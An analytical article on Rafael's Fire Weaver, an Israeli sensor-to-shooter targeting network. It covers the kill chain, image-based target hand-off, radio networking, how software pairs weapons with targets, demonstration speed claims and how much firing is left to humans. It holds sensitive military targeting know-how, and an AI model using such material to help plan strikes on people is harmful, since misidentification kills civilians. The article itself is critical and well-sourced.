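# Fire Weaver: Rafael's sensor-to-shooter network and AI-assisted targeting

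## What Fire Weaver is and why it was built

Fire Weaver is a military network that links sensors, such as drones, observation posts and soldiers' binoculars, to weapons, such as tanks, mortars and guided missiles. Its maker, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, is an arms company owned by the Israeli state. When a sensor marks a target, the software works out which weapon is best placed to hit it, a match Rafael calls a pairing, and the target then appears in that weapon's sight. In Israel the system is also called "smart trigger", according to the trade publication Defense Update. *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023), a study of Israeli defence AI, spells the name SmartTrigger.

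Rafael developed Fire Weaver with the ground forces of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the defence ministry's Directorate of Defense Research and Development (DDR&D, or MAFAT in Hebrew). How the three divided the cost is not public. EDR Magazine's *IDF chooses RAFAEL's FIRE WEAVER networked Sensor-to-Shooter system for its digitized battlespace* (2020), which announced the army's purchase, lists the partners but gives no development cost or breakdown. The state probably paid for at least the last stage of development, since Defense Update reported that two years of full-scale development would follow the ministry's contract. How much of its own money Rafael spent before then is unknown.

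### The kill chain

Armed forces commonly divide an attack into six steps, together called the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, who predicted in October 1996 that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

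The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the fullest public description of the steps, though Israeli procedures may differ in detail. The first step, "find", is detecting something that might be a target. In the second, "fix", operators point more sensors at it until they know what it is and where it is, precisely enough to attack. They then "track" it, and if they lose sight of it they may have to fix or even find it again. In the fourth step, "target", staff decide what effect they want, check the restrictions (the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians), pick a weapon and get approval. The fifth step, "engage", is confirming that the target is hostile and sending the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. The last step, "assess", is determining whether the strike worked and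 whether another is needed.

The fourth step can take the longest, according to the U.S. Air Force, because many conditions must be met at once. A suitable weapon must be in range and have ammunition, and somebody must have checked the restrictions. Fire Weaver is used mainly for this step. Air forces can already reduce the delay by using armed drones. A drone that spots a target can often attack it too, so finding and fixing happen almost together and the long coordination may be unnecessary. Fire Weaver is, in effect, an attempt to save the same time when the sensor and the weapon are in different places and belong to different units.

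The sensor-to-shooter loop is the part of the chain that runs from detecting a target to having a weapon ready to fire at it or, in some definitions, to firing. It does not include assessment. A "shooter" is any weapon with its crew, though some writers prefer "effector". A loop that ends when the weapon is ready is shorter than one that ends with the shot, so a quoted time is hard to interpret without knowing which end point the speaker meant.

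A made-up but ordinary case shows why passing a target by radio is slow. An infantry squad in a town sees a man with an anti-tank launcher at a third-floor window. The squad leader radios the company commander, describes the building and reads out a map grid. Staff at the commander's post write down the grid, read it back and ask who can hit the target. A tank two streets away may be able to. Someone checks that no friendly soldiers are in the next house, and someone approves the shot. The tank crew then plots the grid and looks for the window, but they are facing the building from another side, and a grid reference gives a position on the ground, not a floor. They have to ask which window, and by then the man has gone.

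Jamming makes this worse. Israel Defense's *Rafael Launches New Networked Attack System* quotes Rafael's chief executive, Yoav Har-Even, telling Jane's that passing grid coordinates "only works if your GPS is not being jammed". To address this, Rafael uses a method called Match Guide, which marks the target by matching images to a shared 3D model, so the tank crew sees the same window from its own angle.

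### The problem as Rafael put it

The best account of why Rafael built the system is a 2018 interview with the head of the company's land innovation centre, Israel Defense's *Rendering the Target Lifecycle Factor Irrelevant*. The magazine gave his name as Shmulik O. He is Shmulik Olanski, who was chief of the IDF's Armoured Corps until 2017 (Valpolini, *Rafael Innovation Program Center*, based on a 2020 interview with him). Olanski therefore knows the army's problems at first hand, but his account of them, which follows, is also that of someone selling the solution.

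Olanski argued that regular armies now seldom meet columns of enemy armour. They meet one person or a small team who come out to do one job and then disappear. Such a target appears for only a few seconds, and the same person can easily switch between looking like a fighter and looking like a civilian. Most of Israel's fighting also takes place in built-up areas full of civilians, where troops have no clear line of sight, radio contact comes and goes, and a miss can kill bystanders. He said the army's average loop in Operation Protective Edge, the 2014 Gaza war, took a few minutes, which he thought made the army irrelevant on that battlefield.

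Olanski's next complaint was that help from the other services did not arrive in time. Some years earlier the IDF had decided to fight with its services combined, which made every company commander responsible for working with the air force and the navy as well as the company's own troops. Olanski said that before a mission a soldier hears that he has the whole IDF behind him, but when he needs it, "the people at the command center fail to understand what he wants". A system in which "everyone in the network sees the same pixel" was supposed to fix this by giving the infantryman and the distant crew the same way to point things out.

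The third reason is the amount of data a battlefield generates, which Olanski said no soldier can process in the seconds that a target lasts. Two years later he told Valpolini that even a battalion or company commander now deals with far more information, from more sensors and about more weapons, than twenty years ago. Of the three reasons, only this one supports having software make part of the decision by proposing the weapon, because the remedy for slow reporting and muddled coordinates is a better map and a better radio network.

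The general problem Rafael describes is real. The U.S. Air Force also warns that some targets are fleeting and that an attack may have to be ready within minutes. But it warns too that haste leaves less time to coordinate, reduces analysis of which munition suits the job, and increases the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Olanski's figures for how long targets last and how slow the army was came without data that an outsider could check.

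If, as he describes, an enemy can pass for a civilian within seconds, then much of the difficulty lies in the "fix" step, in knowing who the person at the window is. Faster pairing helps by shortening the time between the identification and the shot, but it does not make the identification more accurate.

Seth Frantzman raised a more practical doubt in the Middle East Forum's *How Israel's 'Fire Weaver' Will Further Its Qualitative Military Edge*. He noted that such equipment turns battle into something like a video game on several screens, and that it is useless if soldiers find it distracting or use it badly. He was otherwise sympathetic to the system. He agreed that infantrymen wait "precious minutes" for support, and he linked Fire Weaver to "Momentum", the IDF's plan for a faster and more precise army.

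### A strike system and not a C4I system

Rafael has always insisted that Fire Weaver is not a C4I system. C4I (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence) systems are the software that headquarters use to follow and direct their forces. Olanski told Israel Defense that one could call any exchange between computers command and control, but that Rafael had tuned Fire Weaver's accuracy, timing and decision process for striking targets. He called it "a weapon system that links between the sensor and the shooter".

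A C4I system gives a commander a picture of the battle, and the commander then issues orders. Fire Weaver instead marks the target in the gunner's own sight, along with friendly positions and sensitive places nearby. The commander still controls the process from a screen, but has a narrower role than with a C4I system.

When the IDF bought Fire Weaver, it already had C4I software called the Digital Army Program, or Tzayad, from Elbit Systems, another large Israeli arms company. Defense Update reported that the plan was to run the two together, with C4I at headquarters and command level and Fire Weaver at battalion level and below. The launch report in Israel Defense places Fire Weaver "above" C4I systems, which can also be true because the software is a layer on top of equipment an army already has, even though it is used lower in the chain of command. Lye's *AI on the battlefield* quotes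 Rafael's description of it as an "open and modular software application" that works with existing battle management systems and soldiers' tactical computers. Selling it as an addition to existing systems made sense, because few armies will replace their command software to buy a targeting network, and in Israel that software came from a competitor.

However, Tzayad was never only a tool for headquarters, so Rafael's distinction between it and Fire Weaver was less clear than Rafael suggested, and it is becoming less so. Elbit describes Tzayad as a network that connects command posts with small units and shares targets among them, according to Egozi, in *Elbit to Develop IDF's Next-Gen "Digital Ground Army" With New AI Features*. It can also take the coordinates of an anti-tank threat from Trophy, a system that protects tanks against missiles, and send them to tank crews automatically. Elbit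 Systems has also announced contracts worth over $100 million, partly for border defence and partly for the next generation of Tzayad, which is meant to speed up sensor-to-shooter loops and add AI support for tactical decisions. The customer is DDR&D, the directorate that helped develop Fire Weaver. Elbit did not mention Fire Weaver, so it is unclear whether the new Tzayad will supply data to Rafael's system or perform some of its functions.

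### Gospel, Lavender and Fire Factory

Since the Gaza war began in October 2023, lists of Israeli military software have often included Fire Weaver. In 2024, Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, named it among eight systems that the IDF has allegedly used in Gaza, and placed several of them on the kill chain.

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines large data sets to identify buildings and other structures that might be military targets. Lavender cross-references intelligence sources to identify people as possible targets. Fire Factory calculates munition loads for targets the military has already approved, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023).

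Gospel and Lavender thus belong to the "find" and "fix" steps, and Fire Factory organises the "engage" step for air strikes. Fire Weaver covers the "target" and "engage" steps in a ground battle. In Liu's reading, only Fire Weaver, of the four, connects directly to weapons.

Confusing Fire Weaver with Gospel or Lavender is misleading because the systems can fail in different ways. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If a database wrongly marks a man as a fighter, the mistake may be weeks old before anyone acts on it. Fire Weaver works from live sensor data, so its typical failures would be misreading a figure at a window, marking the wrong house, or losing track of a friendly patrol. Evidence against Lavender is therefore not evidence against Fire Weaver, and assurances about one do not apply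 to the other. The IDF (2024) presents Gospel and Lavender as aids to intelligence analysis and disputes press reports that they select strike targets autonomously. Even if that is entirely correct, it does not establish how much a commander using Fire Weaver may delegate to the software.

Fire Factory is the easiest system to confuse with Fire Weaver, since the names are alike and both match weapons to targets. Fire Factory does what the U.S. Air Force calls deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners know in advance. In American practice, detailed planning for such strikes generally begins 72 hours before the day they take place. Fire Factory handles thousands of targets at a time and puts raids together quickly, but human operators vet and approve the individual targets and the raid plans, as an IDF official said in The Japan Times (2023). Fire Weaver does dynamic targeting,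 which deals with targets as they turn up. It serves a battalion in contact with the enemy, which has far less time for vetting.

### Development and unveiling

Much of Fire Weaver came from older Rafael products. Olanski told Valpolini that the company first developed Match Guide for air-to-ground missiles, which compare camera images with a stored map. He told Israel Defense that Rafael drew on its air-defence systems and on software for training commanders to build the part that chooses the weapon. The army wanted Fire Weaver as part of a wider effort to digitise its ground forces, and the DDR&D officer in charge of the project, a lieutenant colonel identified only as R, compared it to an "operational internet". The three partners have not explained who had the idea first or how they divided the work. Cranny-Evans (2020), writing for Janes, listed the same partners but took the list from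 Rafael's press release.

Rafael first announced Fire Weaver publicly on 11 June 2018 in Paris, for Eurosatory, a large trade fair for land weapons. Aviation & Defence Universe (2018) published the text of the announcement, which also covered a kit that turns unguided rockets into precise ones, a version of Trophy for eight-wheeled vehicles, and Firefly, a small loitering munition for infantry. Rafael said Fire Weaver would connect all sensors and shooters on a single network and manage the attack, including the choice of who fires. It did not mention the ground forces or DDR&D as partners, though Olanski told Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2018* (2018) that the IDF had already seen a demonstration.

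At the same fair, Elbit showed Strike-cell, which was also meant to run many sensors and weapons as one automated network, according to Israel Defense's *Record Number of Israeli Exhibitors at Eurosatory 2018* (2018). Twenty months later, the defence ministry announced that it was buying Fire Weaver.

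## How a target passes from a sensor to a weapon

Most public information about how Fire Weaver engages a target comes from Rafael. Lye took the order of the steps from one of the company's promotional videos. Interviews, press releases and an older Rafael patent give details of some steps, but contain almost nothing about the last step, checking whether the shot worked.

### Detection and classification

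In the earlier example of the man with the anti-tank launcher at a third-floor window, the first step starts with raw observation, which may be a drone's video, the picture from an observation post or what a soldier sees through binoculars. It ends with a marked point labeled as a certain kind of target.

Either a person or software can supply the label. Olanski told Rojkes Dombe (2020), in *Digitizing the Battlefield*, that a soldier can recognise a threat and mark it, and the system then handles the remaining steps. Rafael has developed "smart" binoculars for marking threats. According to Lappin, in *Rafael outlines future infantry concept*, the binoculars also highlight friendly forces, enemies and sensitive sites when the soldier looks towards them. Soldiers can also mark threats with other companies' devices. ASDNews' *Rafael and Safran Team Up on FIRE WEAVER and MOSKITO TI Targeting*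 (2021) reported that Rafael and the optical instrument maker Safran Vectronix had agreed to combine Fire Weaver with Moskito TI, a lightweight target locator.

Rafael's automatic target recognition software uses deep learning to label targets. The company first installed it on its Spice 250 guided bomb to distinguish moving targets from other objects and terrain. iHLS's *RAFAEL is Providing Technological Breakthrough at Individual Soldier Level* describes an infantry version that can classify what a camera shows as a person, a wall or a weapon and feed the target into the main system. The article gives no error rates. *DEFEA 2023* (Valpolini, 2023), a report on a version of Fire Weaver sold to Greece, credits the system with "automatic identification" of targets that a drone has located, but does not explain what the software identifies.

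This step can fail if nobody notices the man or if the label is wrong. Good software may reliably recognise a launcher on a shoulder by its shape, but the label "person" does not show whether a man with no visible weapon is a fighter. The published sequence includes no second check of the label before the software starts looking for a weapon to use against the target.

### Match Guide

The squad now has to show everyone else which window it means. Fire Weaver accepts grid coordinates, a laser spot or a point in an image. The image method is called Match Guide. Rafael was already promoting it at the 2015 Paris Air Show under the slogan "The Pixel Revolution", according to AIN's *Rafael Demonstrates The Pixel Revolution* (2015). Rafael was then selling it for aircraft pods, missiles and guided bombs.

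Rafael's patent *Methods and system for communication and displaying points-of-interest* (Sroka, Solomon and Bar Yosef, 2012) explains how one user can show another where a target is. Two users, such as a squad and a tank, look at the same area from different directions and hold the same reference image of it. Each user's computer matches its live camera picture to the reference image and works out a mapping from the picture to the image, M₁ for the squad and M₂ for the tank, typically as a matrix of conversion coefficients. When the squad marks a point p₁ in its picture, its computer converts the point into a reference coordinate, c = M₁(p₁). The radio sends only c, perhaps with a few words of description. The tank's computer applies its mapping in reverse, p₂ = M₂⁻¹(c), and draws a symbol at p₂ in the tank's picture. The transfer is almost instant if the computers keep the mappings up to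 date as the cameras move.

The patent predates Fire Weaver and uses a photographic reference image, typically resembling an aerial photograph, whereas Fire Weaver uses a 3D model. The patent therefore explains the idea but not the present software. The 3D model is useful in a town because it has a separate point for each window in a column, all of which would share one point in a picture taken from straight above.

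The method does without GPS, but not without a model. Rafael told Valpolini that a tactical unit can produce one "in a matter of hours", using equipment that drones can carry, and that a model with higher resolution gives higher accuracy. Rafael's usual figure for accuracy, "within a few pixels", therefore means little on its own. If a pixel covers ten centimetres of wall, an error of three pixels is harmless. If it covers half a metre, the same error is a metre and a half, which may be enough to mark the neighbouring window. (These sizes are only examples.)

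The match can also fail if too much of the scene has changed since the reference image was made. Sroka and colleagues note that the target itself need not appear in that image, as with a burning vehicle that was not there at the time. But heavy shelling changes the walls and rooflines that the software has to recognise, and a model made that morning may be out of date by the afternoon. A zoomed-in view often contains too little detail to match reliably, so the patent's preferred method first matches it to a wider picture and then matches the wider picture to the reference.

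iHLS's *MatchGuide* repeats Rafael's claim that the method works with any type of electro-optical sensor, at any time of day and under partial cloud. That article is about helicopters, fighter aircraft and drones, which look down on a large area. A gunner at street level may see two house fronts and a lot of dust, so success from the air is weak evidence for success on the ground.

Grid references work with nearly any weapon but usually depend on GPS. Laser designation is precise, but somebody has to stay in view of the target to keep a beam on it. Rafael presents both methods as complements to Match Guide.

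### The radio network and the interface box

Once the squad has marked the window, the system sends the point and some accompanying data, so it needs less bandwidth than one that relies on pictures, video or speech, Defense Update reported. The software sends information about an action only to the people involved, which also saves bandwidth and keeps other users' screens uncluttered.

Olanski told Israel Defense in 2018 that "without a battlefield communication infrastructure, the system will not function." He added that Fire Weaver performs better the more the network resembles a mesh, in which every radio can relay messages for the others and no central mast is needed. Fire Weaver can use different makes of radio, and by the time of the interview Rafael had demonstrated it with equipment from Motorola and the Israeli company ELTA, as well as with its own mesh radio, BNET.

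*A Web for the Battlefield* (Rojkes Dombe, 2018) gives Rafael's figures for BNET. Each node adds at most 100 milliseconds of delay, and in a field trial for the IDF, groups that had lost contact with the network rejoined it in under five seconds. With that delay per node, a message relayed through ten radios arrives within about a second, so the radios are unlikely to be the slow part of an engagement as long as they are connected. An earlier paper by Rafael engineers, *An Innovative SDR Architecture and MANET with Simultaneous Multiple Channel Reception* (Weiss, Wermuth and Avadis, 2012), presented a BNET design that receives more than 20 channels at once, when other modern mesh radios received only one.

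The same interview with Rafael covers two limits. Bandwidth falls as the number of nodes grows, although Rafael maintained that its applications would not suffer. And BNET can choose free frequencies by itself only if every radio in the network is a BNET, or if the other manufacturers share their algorithms. Armies normally have radios from several suppliers, so they may not get the performance Rafael quotes.

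Match Guide gets around GPS jamming, but an enemy who can jam GPS may also be able to jam radio. BNET's frequency switching should help, though no public figures show how well it works against a capable opponent. A partial failure may be worse than a complete one. If the whole network goes down, the squad knows it and switches to voice radio or does without. If a single patrol drops out, the others' screens may still show its position from some minutes ago, and a safety distance calculated from that position would be wrong. There is no public information on how Fire Weaver treats a friendly unit that has stopped reporting.

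It is also unclear how much of the network depends on one machine. Valpolini describes the Fire Weaver Core as the central computer that manages the data, while Defense Update calls it a "distributed brain". A central computer would be a single point of failure. A distributed system would survive the loss of one part, but its parts could then be working from different information about the battle.

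Weapons join the network through an interface, which Rafael builds into some of its own products, including the Spike missile family, Spice 250 and Firefly. For older equipment and other companies' weapons, it makes a box with a circuit board that links the existing fire controls to the network. At a demonstration for the IDF, Rafael connected an Elbit mortar, a tank, an Elbit Skylark drone, a surveillance system from Asio Technologies and a Spike missile. Olanski told Rojkes Dombe that the army keeps its existing weapon interfaces, but that a weapon must meet a minimum set of preconditions, which he did not list. Presumably it must at least report its location and remaining ammunition. If a crew has to enter its ammunition by hand and forgets, the software will keep offering an empty weapon.

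### How the software chooses a shooter

Fire Weaver then uses the state of every connected weapon to pair the marked target with one of them. Rafael's press release, in Joint Forces News' *Israel Chooses RAFAEL FIRE WEAVER* (2020), lists the main inputs as location, line of sight, effectiveness and current ammunition. Olanski told Rojkes Dombe that the system also considers collateral damage and the ratio of cost to effectiveness.

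Defense Update compares the process to a tender, in which a unit in contact with the enemy publishes a call for fire and the weapons "bid" for it. Among the weapons that are in range, ready and within the safety limits, the winner is the one that can do the job soonest and at the lowest cost.

Commanders set rules beforehand that narrow the choice. These can include rules of engagement, no-fire zones, safety distances around friendly troops, time limits for an attack and restrictions on the type of weapon by area. In one of Olanski's examples, an officer allows only precision-guided munitions in one neighbourhood, which would exclude ordinary mortar fire. Because customers enter their own rules and doctrine, Rafael can sell the system to armies that fight differently from the IDF.

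Rafael has not published the algorithm, so it is unclear to outsiders whether civilian harm acts as a limit or a penalty. A limit would rule out any weapon whose expected harm is too high, whatever its other merits, while a penalty would only lower the weapon's score, and a high enough chance of success could outweigh it. Keep-out zones are clearly limits. But the press release refers to "minimising" collateral damage, and Olanski named it among the parameters that go into a "weighting calculation", which sounds more like a penalty. The system may use both, with a fixed ceiling on expected harm and a penalty below it.

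The role of machine learning is just as vague. Olanski said in 2018 that the decision engine was based on it, and Valpolini reported in 2020 that AI was key to the system's "self-learning process". But *AEWE ~ US Army Assesses Rafael Fire Weaver* (Joint Forces News, 2021), a press release about a demonstration for the US Army, attributes the pairings to "a predetermined set of rules" under the commander's control. These statements are compatible, since a learned model can work within fixed rules, but Rafael has not explained which part learns, from what data, or whether it keeps learning after delivery. If it does, the system could come to behave differently from the version the army tested and approved.

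Much of what Rafael describes needs no machine learning. A program can check range, ammunition and forbidden zones with simple rules, then use ordinary optimisation to pick the best of the remaining weapons. Machine learning would be more useful for recognising objects in images, or for estimating how likely a given weapon is to hit a given kind of target. It can also be used for the assignment itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Decentralized Weapon-Target Assignment and Guidance*, Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues (2024) offered two ways to allocate interceptors to a group of incoming missiles, using either reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, or a plain greedy search. Both methods can pair weapons with targets, so Fire Weaver's pairings are no evidence of which one it uses. Rafael also has a simulator for calibrating the system, but calibration could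 mean training a model or just engineers adjusting the weights by hand.

Descriptions of Puzzle, a newer Rafael product that also assigns targets to weapons, do not fill the gap either. A Rafael vice-president acknowledged in *Paris Air Show 2023* (Savage, 2023) that the two are similar, but said that Puzzle suits larger forces and longer-range missions and has more advanced decision-making. Puzzle's Force component builds fire plans and simulates their outcomes, according to *Rafael Unveils Next-Generation Puzzle Ai Decision-Support Suite At Singapore Airshow 2026* (Egozi, 2026). It is not known whether Fire Weaver does anything similar.

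### A textbook example of pairing

The assignment problem, a standard exercise in optimisation, shows why the method matters. This example uses invented numbers and is not Rafael's method. Two shooters face two targets, and each shooter takes a different target. The aim is to maximise the expected number of targets hit, which is the sum of the success probabilities.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
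| Shooter 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Shooter 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The best plan assigns shooter 1 to its second-best option, target B, and shooter 2 to target A, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. This is a third more than the same two weapons achieve under the obvious approach of taking the best single pairing first, which assigns shooter 1 to target A at 0.9 and leaves shooter 2 with target B at 0.3, for a total of 1.2.

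A tender can have the same problem. If the call for target A goes out first, shooter 1 makes the better bid and wins, and no good shooter is left for target B. According to Rafael's press release, Fire Weaver calculates the optimal shooter "for each target", which, read literally, is the 1.2 approach. But Defense Update reported that the system can process several requests at once, and Dynamit Nobel Defence's *FIRE WEAVER* (2021), a brochure from a German partner, advertises automated preselection of weapons both for individual targets and for large numbers of them, so the system may well compare whole plans.

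Ten shooters can be paired with ten targets in 3,628,800 ways. That is too many for a person to compare, but standard algorithms let a computer easily find the best plan without checking every one. The problem becomes much harder when several weapons may fire at the same target or when new targets keep arriving. Approximate methods, whether or not they use machine learning, are then more attractive.

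Now suppose that a friendly patrol is close to target A and that shooter 2's weapon is too imprecise to use near it. The commander's rules forbid that pairing, which rules out the plan that scored 1.6. The best remaining plan assigns shooter 1 to A and shooter 2 to B, and scores 1.2. The restriction lowers the expected number of hits by 0.4. The rule is working as it should, but a commander who looks only at the score will see every safety rule as a loss.

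The score also rests on the assumption that A and B are lawful targets. If the man at B is a resident carrying a length of pipe, the best plan is still worth 1.6, and it raises the chance of hitting him from 0.3 to 0.8. A better pairing algorithm makes the consequences of a wrong classification worse because it makes a hit on the misidentified target more likely.

### Hand-off, firing and damage assessment

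Once a weapon is selected, the symbol appears in its sight. The patent by Sroka and colleagues describes an arrow that shows which way to turn, and how far, if the weapon is pointing elsewhere. It also covers equipment that turns towards the marked point automatically, but there is no public information on whether any weapon connected to Fire Weaver does this. Missiles with a camera carry scene-matching software, so they can find the marked point themselves.

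The hand-off removes the argument over which window the squad meant. But the symbol marks a place, so if the man has moved to the next room, it stays at the old window unless a sensor is still following him and updates it. An error in the matching would also be hard to notice, because a symbol two metres off looks as exact as a correct one. A crew that can see the man will notice that something is wrong, but a mortar crew behind a hill can't see him and depends entirely on the sensor.

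According to a Rafael representative in Cranny-Evans's report, a battalion command post has to approve the engagement and the operators of both the sensor and the weapon have to agree to it before the weapon fires, although commanders can choose how much of the process to automate. The officer at the Fire Management Terminal, the screen that controls the system, can also reject or change the proposed solution.

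Whether a mistake can be corrected after firing depends on the weapon. The Greek version uses the Spike NLOS, a missile with a range of 32 kilometres when launched from the ground. It keeps a data link to its operator and can switch to a new target in flight. Operators cannot redirect a tank shell or an ordinary mortar bomb, so when Fire Weaver pairs a target with one of those, someone has to catch any mistake before firing.

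The sources give little detail on damage assessment. Dynamit Nobel Defence's *FIRE WEAVER*, an undated product page, includes it in the process that the system supports but does not describe how it works. In principle, the sensor that found the target could keep watching and mark it as destroyed, and the software would then remove it from the list and subtract the ammunition used. Smoke, a collapsed wall or a drone that has already flown on would leave the result uncertain. An armed man could remain in the building if the target is wrongly marked as destroyed, while wrongly marking it as still active could lead to a second strike on a house where neighbours may by then be helping the wounded.

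Rafael also states that Fire Weaver complies with MIL-STD-882, an American military standard for system safety that sets out how developers should identify, rate and reduce hazards. Compliance is some evidence that engineers have looked for dangerous faults, but it does not show how often the system mislabels a person or marks the wrong window, and Rafael has not published those error rates.

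## Speed, human control and the law

### The Elyakim demonstration

The most precise public figures for Fire Weaver's speed come from Olanski, who told Israel Defense about a demonstration "last month" at Elyakim, an army base in northern Israel. The interview is undated, but the page numbering on the magazine's website puts it between Israel Defense's *A New Issue of Israel Defense* (2018), dated 13 August, and *Syria Accidentally Downed Russian Aircraft Following Israeli Strike on Latakia*, about a plane lost on 17 September. The demonstration probably took place in July or August 2018, which fits with Rapaport's report in *Fire Weaver vs. Arson Terror* that June that soldiers would soon try the system in the major summer exercises.

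This was presumably the demonstration at which Rafael connected the Elbit mortar and drone, the tank, the Asio surveillance system and the Spike missile. The tank came from MANTAK, the defence ministry's tank directorate, and ELTA supplied the radio equipment. Rafael also connected sensors from smaller companies that work with DDR&D.

Olanski said the system closed a sensor-to-shooter loop in 17 seconds and took 40 seconds to get from an observation post to the launch of a Spike. He gave a figure of a "few minutes" for the 2014 Gaza war. If that means three minutes, the Spike launch was four and a half times as fast and the 17-second loop more than ten times as fast.

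The comparison is uneven because the 2014 figure is an average for an army at war, while the other two come from a demonstration by the maker. Olanski did not say how many runs there were or whether 17 seconds was typical or the best result. Nor did he mention the distances, whether the crews knew where targets would appear, whether anyone jammed the radios, or how often the system marked or hit the wrong thing. The clock may have started when the target appeared, when a soldier noticed it or only when he marked it. The 40 seconds ended at launch, so they exclude the missile's flight, which would take another 20 seconds over three kilometres at an illustrative speed of 150 metres a second. The 17 seconds may have ended even earlier, when the weapon was ready but had not fired.

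Both times are also longer than the "few seconds" that Olanski says a target lasts. He claimed that Fire Weaver makes this lifetime irrelevant, and that if the enemy speeds up, the system will respond at the same pace. The Elyakim figures do not support that. A man who shows himself for five seconds is gone in either case. The system helps with targets that stay in view for between 17 seconds and a few minutes, such as a team setting up a mortar. When a target appears more briefly, the temptation is to fire at the window after the man has left it, because the symbol is still there.

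Later figures are less precise. Olanski told Valpolini that in an exercise in August 2018 a battalion with Fire Weaver finished its missions in a third of the time taken by battalions with standard equipment, and closed three times as many loops. This at least compares similar units, but he gave no times in seconds. After a US Army trial in 2021, Rafael said soldiers had achieved effects "in seconds where traditionally it would take minutes or longer", according to the Middle East Forum's *The U.S. Army Eyes Israel's Fire Weaver Sensor-to-Shooter System*, but that wording is broad enough to include a time of forty seconds.

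### Where the time is saved

Fire Weaver saves time mostly by replacing conversation. The table compares the radio call about the man with the anti-tank launcher to the same engagement on Fire Weaver. The last column is an inference from how the system works, because there is no public study of which checks soldiers drop.

| Step | By voice radio | With Fire Weaver | What could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
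| Reporting the target | The squad leader describes the building and reads out a grid | A soldier marks the window | The commander's questions about what the man is doing |
| Finding a weapon | Staff ask who can hit it | Software compares the connected weapons | A second opinion from someone who knows the street |
| Checking restrictions | Staff look at maps and call nearby units | Software checks the zones and distances in its memory | Anything nobody has entered |
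| Finding the window | The crew works from a description | A symbol appears in the sight | The crew's own search, and its doubts |
| Approving the shot | An officer decides after hearing the report | An officer accepts or rejects a proposal | Time to consider waiting |

Some of this talk can be cut without harm, since arguments over which window the squad means cause misses as well as delay. "You won't hit the one next to it," a Rafael marketing manager identified only as Michal said in Israel Hayom's *Israel's Rafael reshapes urban-warfare with AI, augmented reality* (2020). She was talking about hitting the right window, but the person behind it may still be the wrong one.

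Other parts of the radio conversation are more useful than they look, because someone may ask whether the man is still armed or remember that families are sheltering in the building. According to Defense Update, the software checks each option against the commander's restrictions, including "legal aspects". But this check will not detect that a family has moved into a house if nobody has updated the map.

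The three human approvals, from the battalion command post and the operators of the sensor and the weapon, have to fit into the time left after the system's other steps. As an invented example, the radios and software might need two seconds and the crew five to aim. If the 17-second loop included all three approvals, that would leave ten seconds for three people, or just over three seconds each if they act in turn. That may be enough time to recognise a launcher on a man's shoulder, but it is very little for working out who else is in the room.

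An army could also use the time it saves to watch targets for longer. If passing on a target takes ten seconds instead of two minutes, the squad can watch the target for another minute and still be faster than before. This is the best humanitarian argument for the system, but it depends on commanders wanting the extra minute. An army that measures success by counting closed sensor-to-shooter loops gives them a reason not to take it.

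### Who pulls the trigger

Olanski told Israel Defense in 2018 that Fire Weaver could offer the best decision and leave the commander to fire, or that "you can allow the system to pull the trigger" under conditions set in advance. He said every level of command would be able to watch the system's decisions in real time.

Later descriptions put more emphasis on the human. Valpolini reported in 2020 that the terminal lets a commander set "levels of autonomous activity" but leaves him the final decision before an attack. In the same article, Olanski described a future tank with two human crew members and an artificial one. The humans would decide whether to shoot, and the software would then choose the weapon, which might be a mortar or another vehicle's gun. This divides decisions between humans and software much more clearly than his 2018 description did, but it was for a different product.

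Accounts of Rafael's statement about the 2021 US trial use the standard terms for human control loosely. A human in the loop must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. A human on the loop supervises and can step in, but the weapon may fire without approval. Rafael promised a "constant human on the loop presence" for lethal decisions, according to both the Middle East Forum and iHLS's *Sensor-to-Shooter System Demonstrated for US Army*. Mönch's *Operational Assessment of Rafael Sensor-to-Shooter Solution* gives the same sentence with "human-in-the-loop", and Lye also wrote that the system keeps a human in the loop for any decision to fire. The trade press therefore described more human control than Rafael's sentence promised. Dynamit Nobel Defence, the German partner, advertises "man-in-the-loop security".

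Both accounts could be true if customers can choose whether the system requires human approval. Olanski would then have been describing what the software allows, while the later sources were describing how armies have used it or how Rafael prefers to present it. The type of weapon also matters, because the system cannot fire on its own if a gunner has to press a physical trigger, whatever the settings. It is not publicly known whether Rafael's interface box can fire a weapon or only pass it a target.

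Olanski said the IDF itself disagreed about how much to delegate. By his account, older commanders wanted tighter control as a situation became more complicated, while younger ones wanted technology to make more of the decisions as the battlefield became more chaotic. His is the only account of this dispute, and it gives no names or numbers, so it doesn't show how common either view was among officers. He added that Rafael had "removed ourselves from that discussion". But Rafael had built the automatic option, and in the same interview he argued that humans make worse decisions in battle than computers do.

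The younger officers are right that people cannot follow everything in a chaotic battle, but chaos also makes conditions set beforehand less reliable. An officer may allow automatic fire into a street because it is empty, and an hour later it may be full of people leaving their homes. The case for delegation is stronger where events are fast but predictable, as in missile defence.

### The Iron Dome comparison

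Olanski's main example was missile defence. He said that in Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, "a computer makes the decision to intercept", and asked whether Israel should stop using it because there is no one to blame for a mistake.

Iron Dome relies on AI to track incoming missiles and schedule interceptor launches, according to Mimran (2026) in the journal *JUSTICE*. Its targets carry nobody, and radar can measure where they are heading. A false alarm usually wastes an interceptor, although debris can fall on people and nearby aircraft may be at risk. Holding fire may let a rocket land on a town. Fire Weaver, by contrast, directs fire at people and buildings, so a false alarm can kill a resident. Waiting is dangerous if the person targeted is about to shoot, but the squad can often take cover and keep watching.

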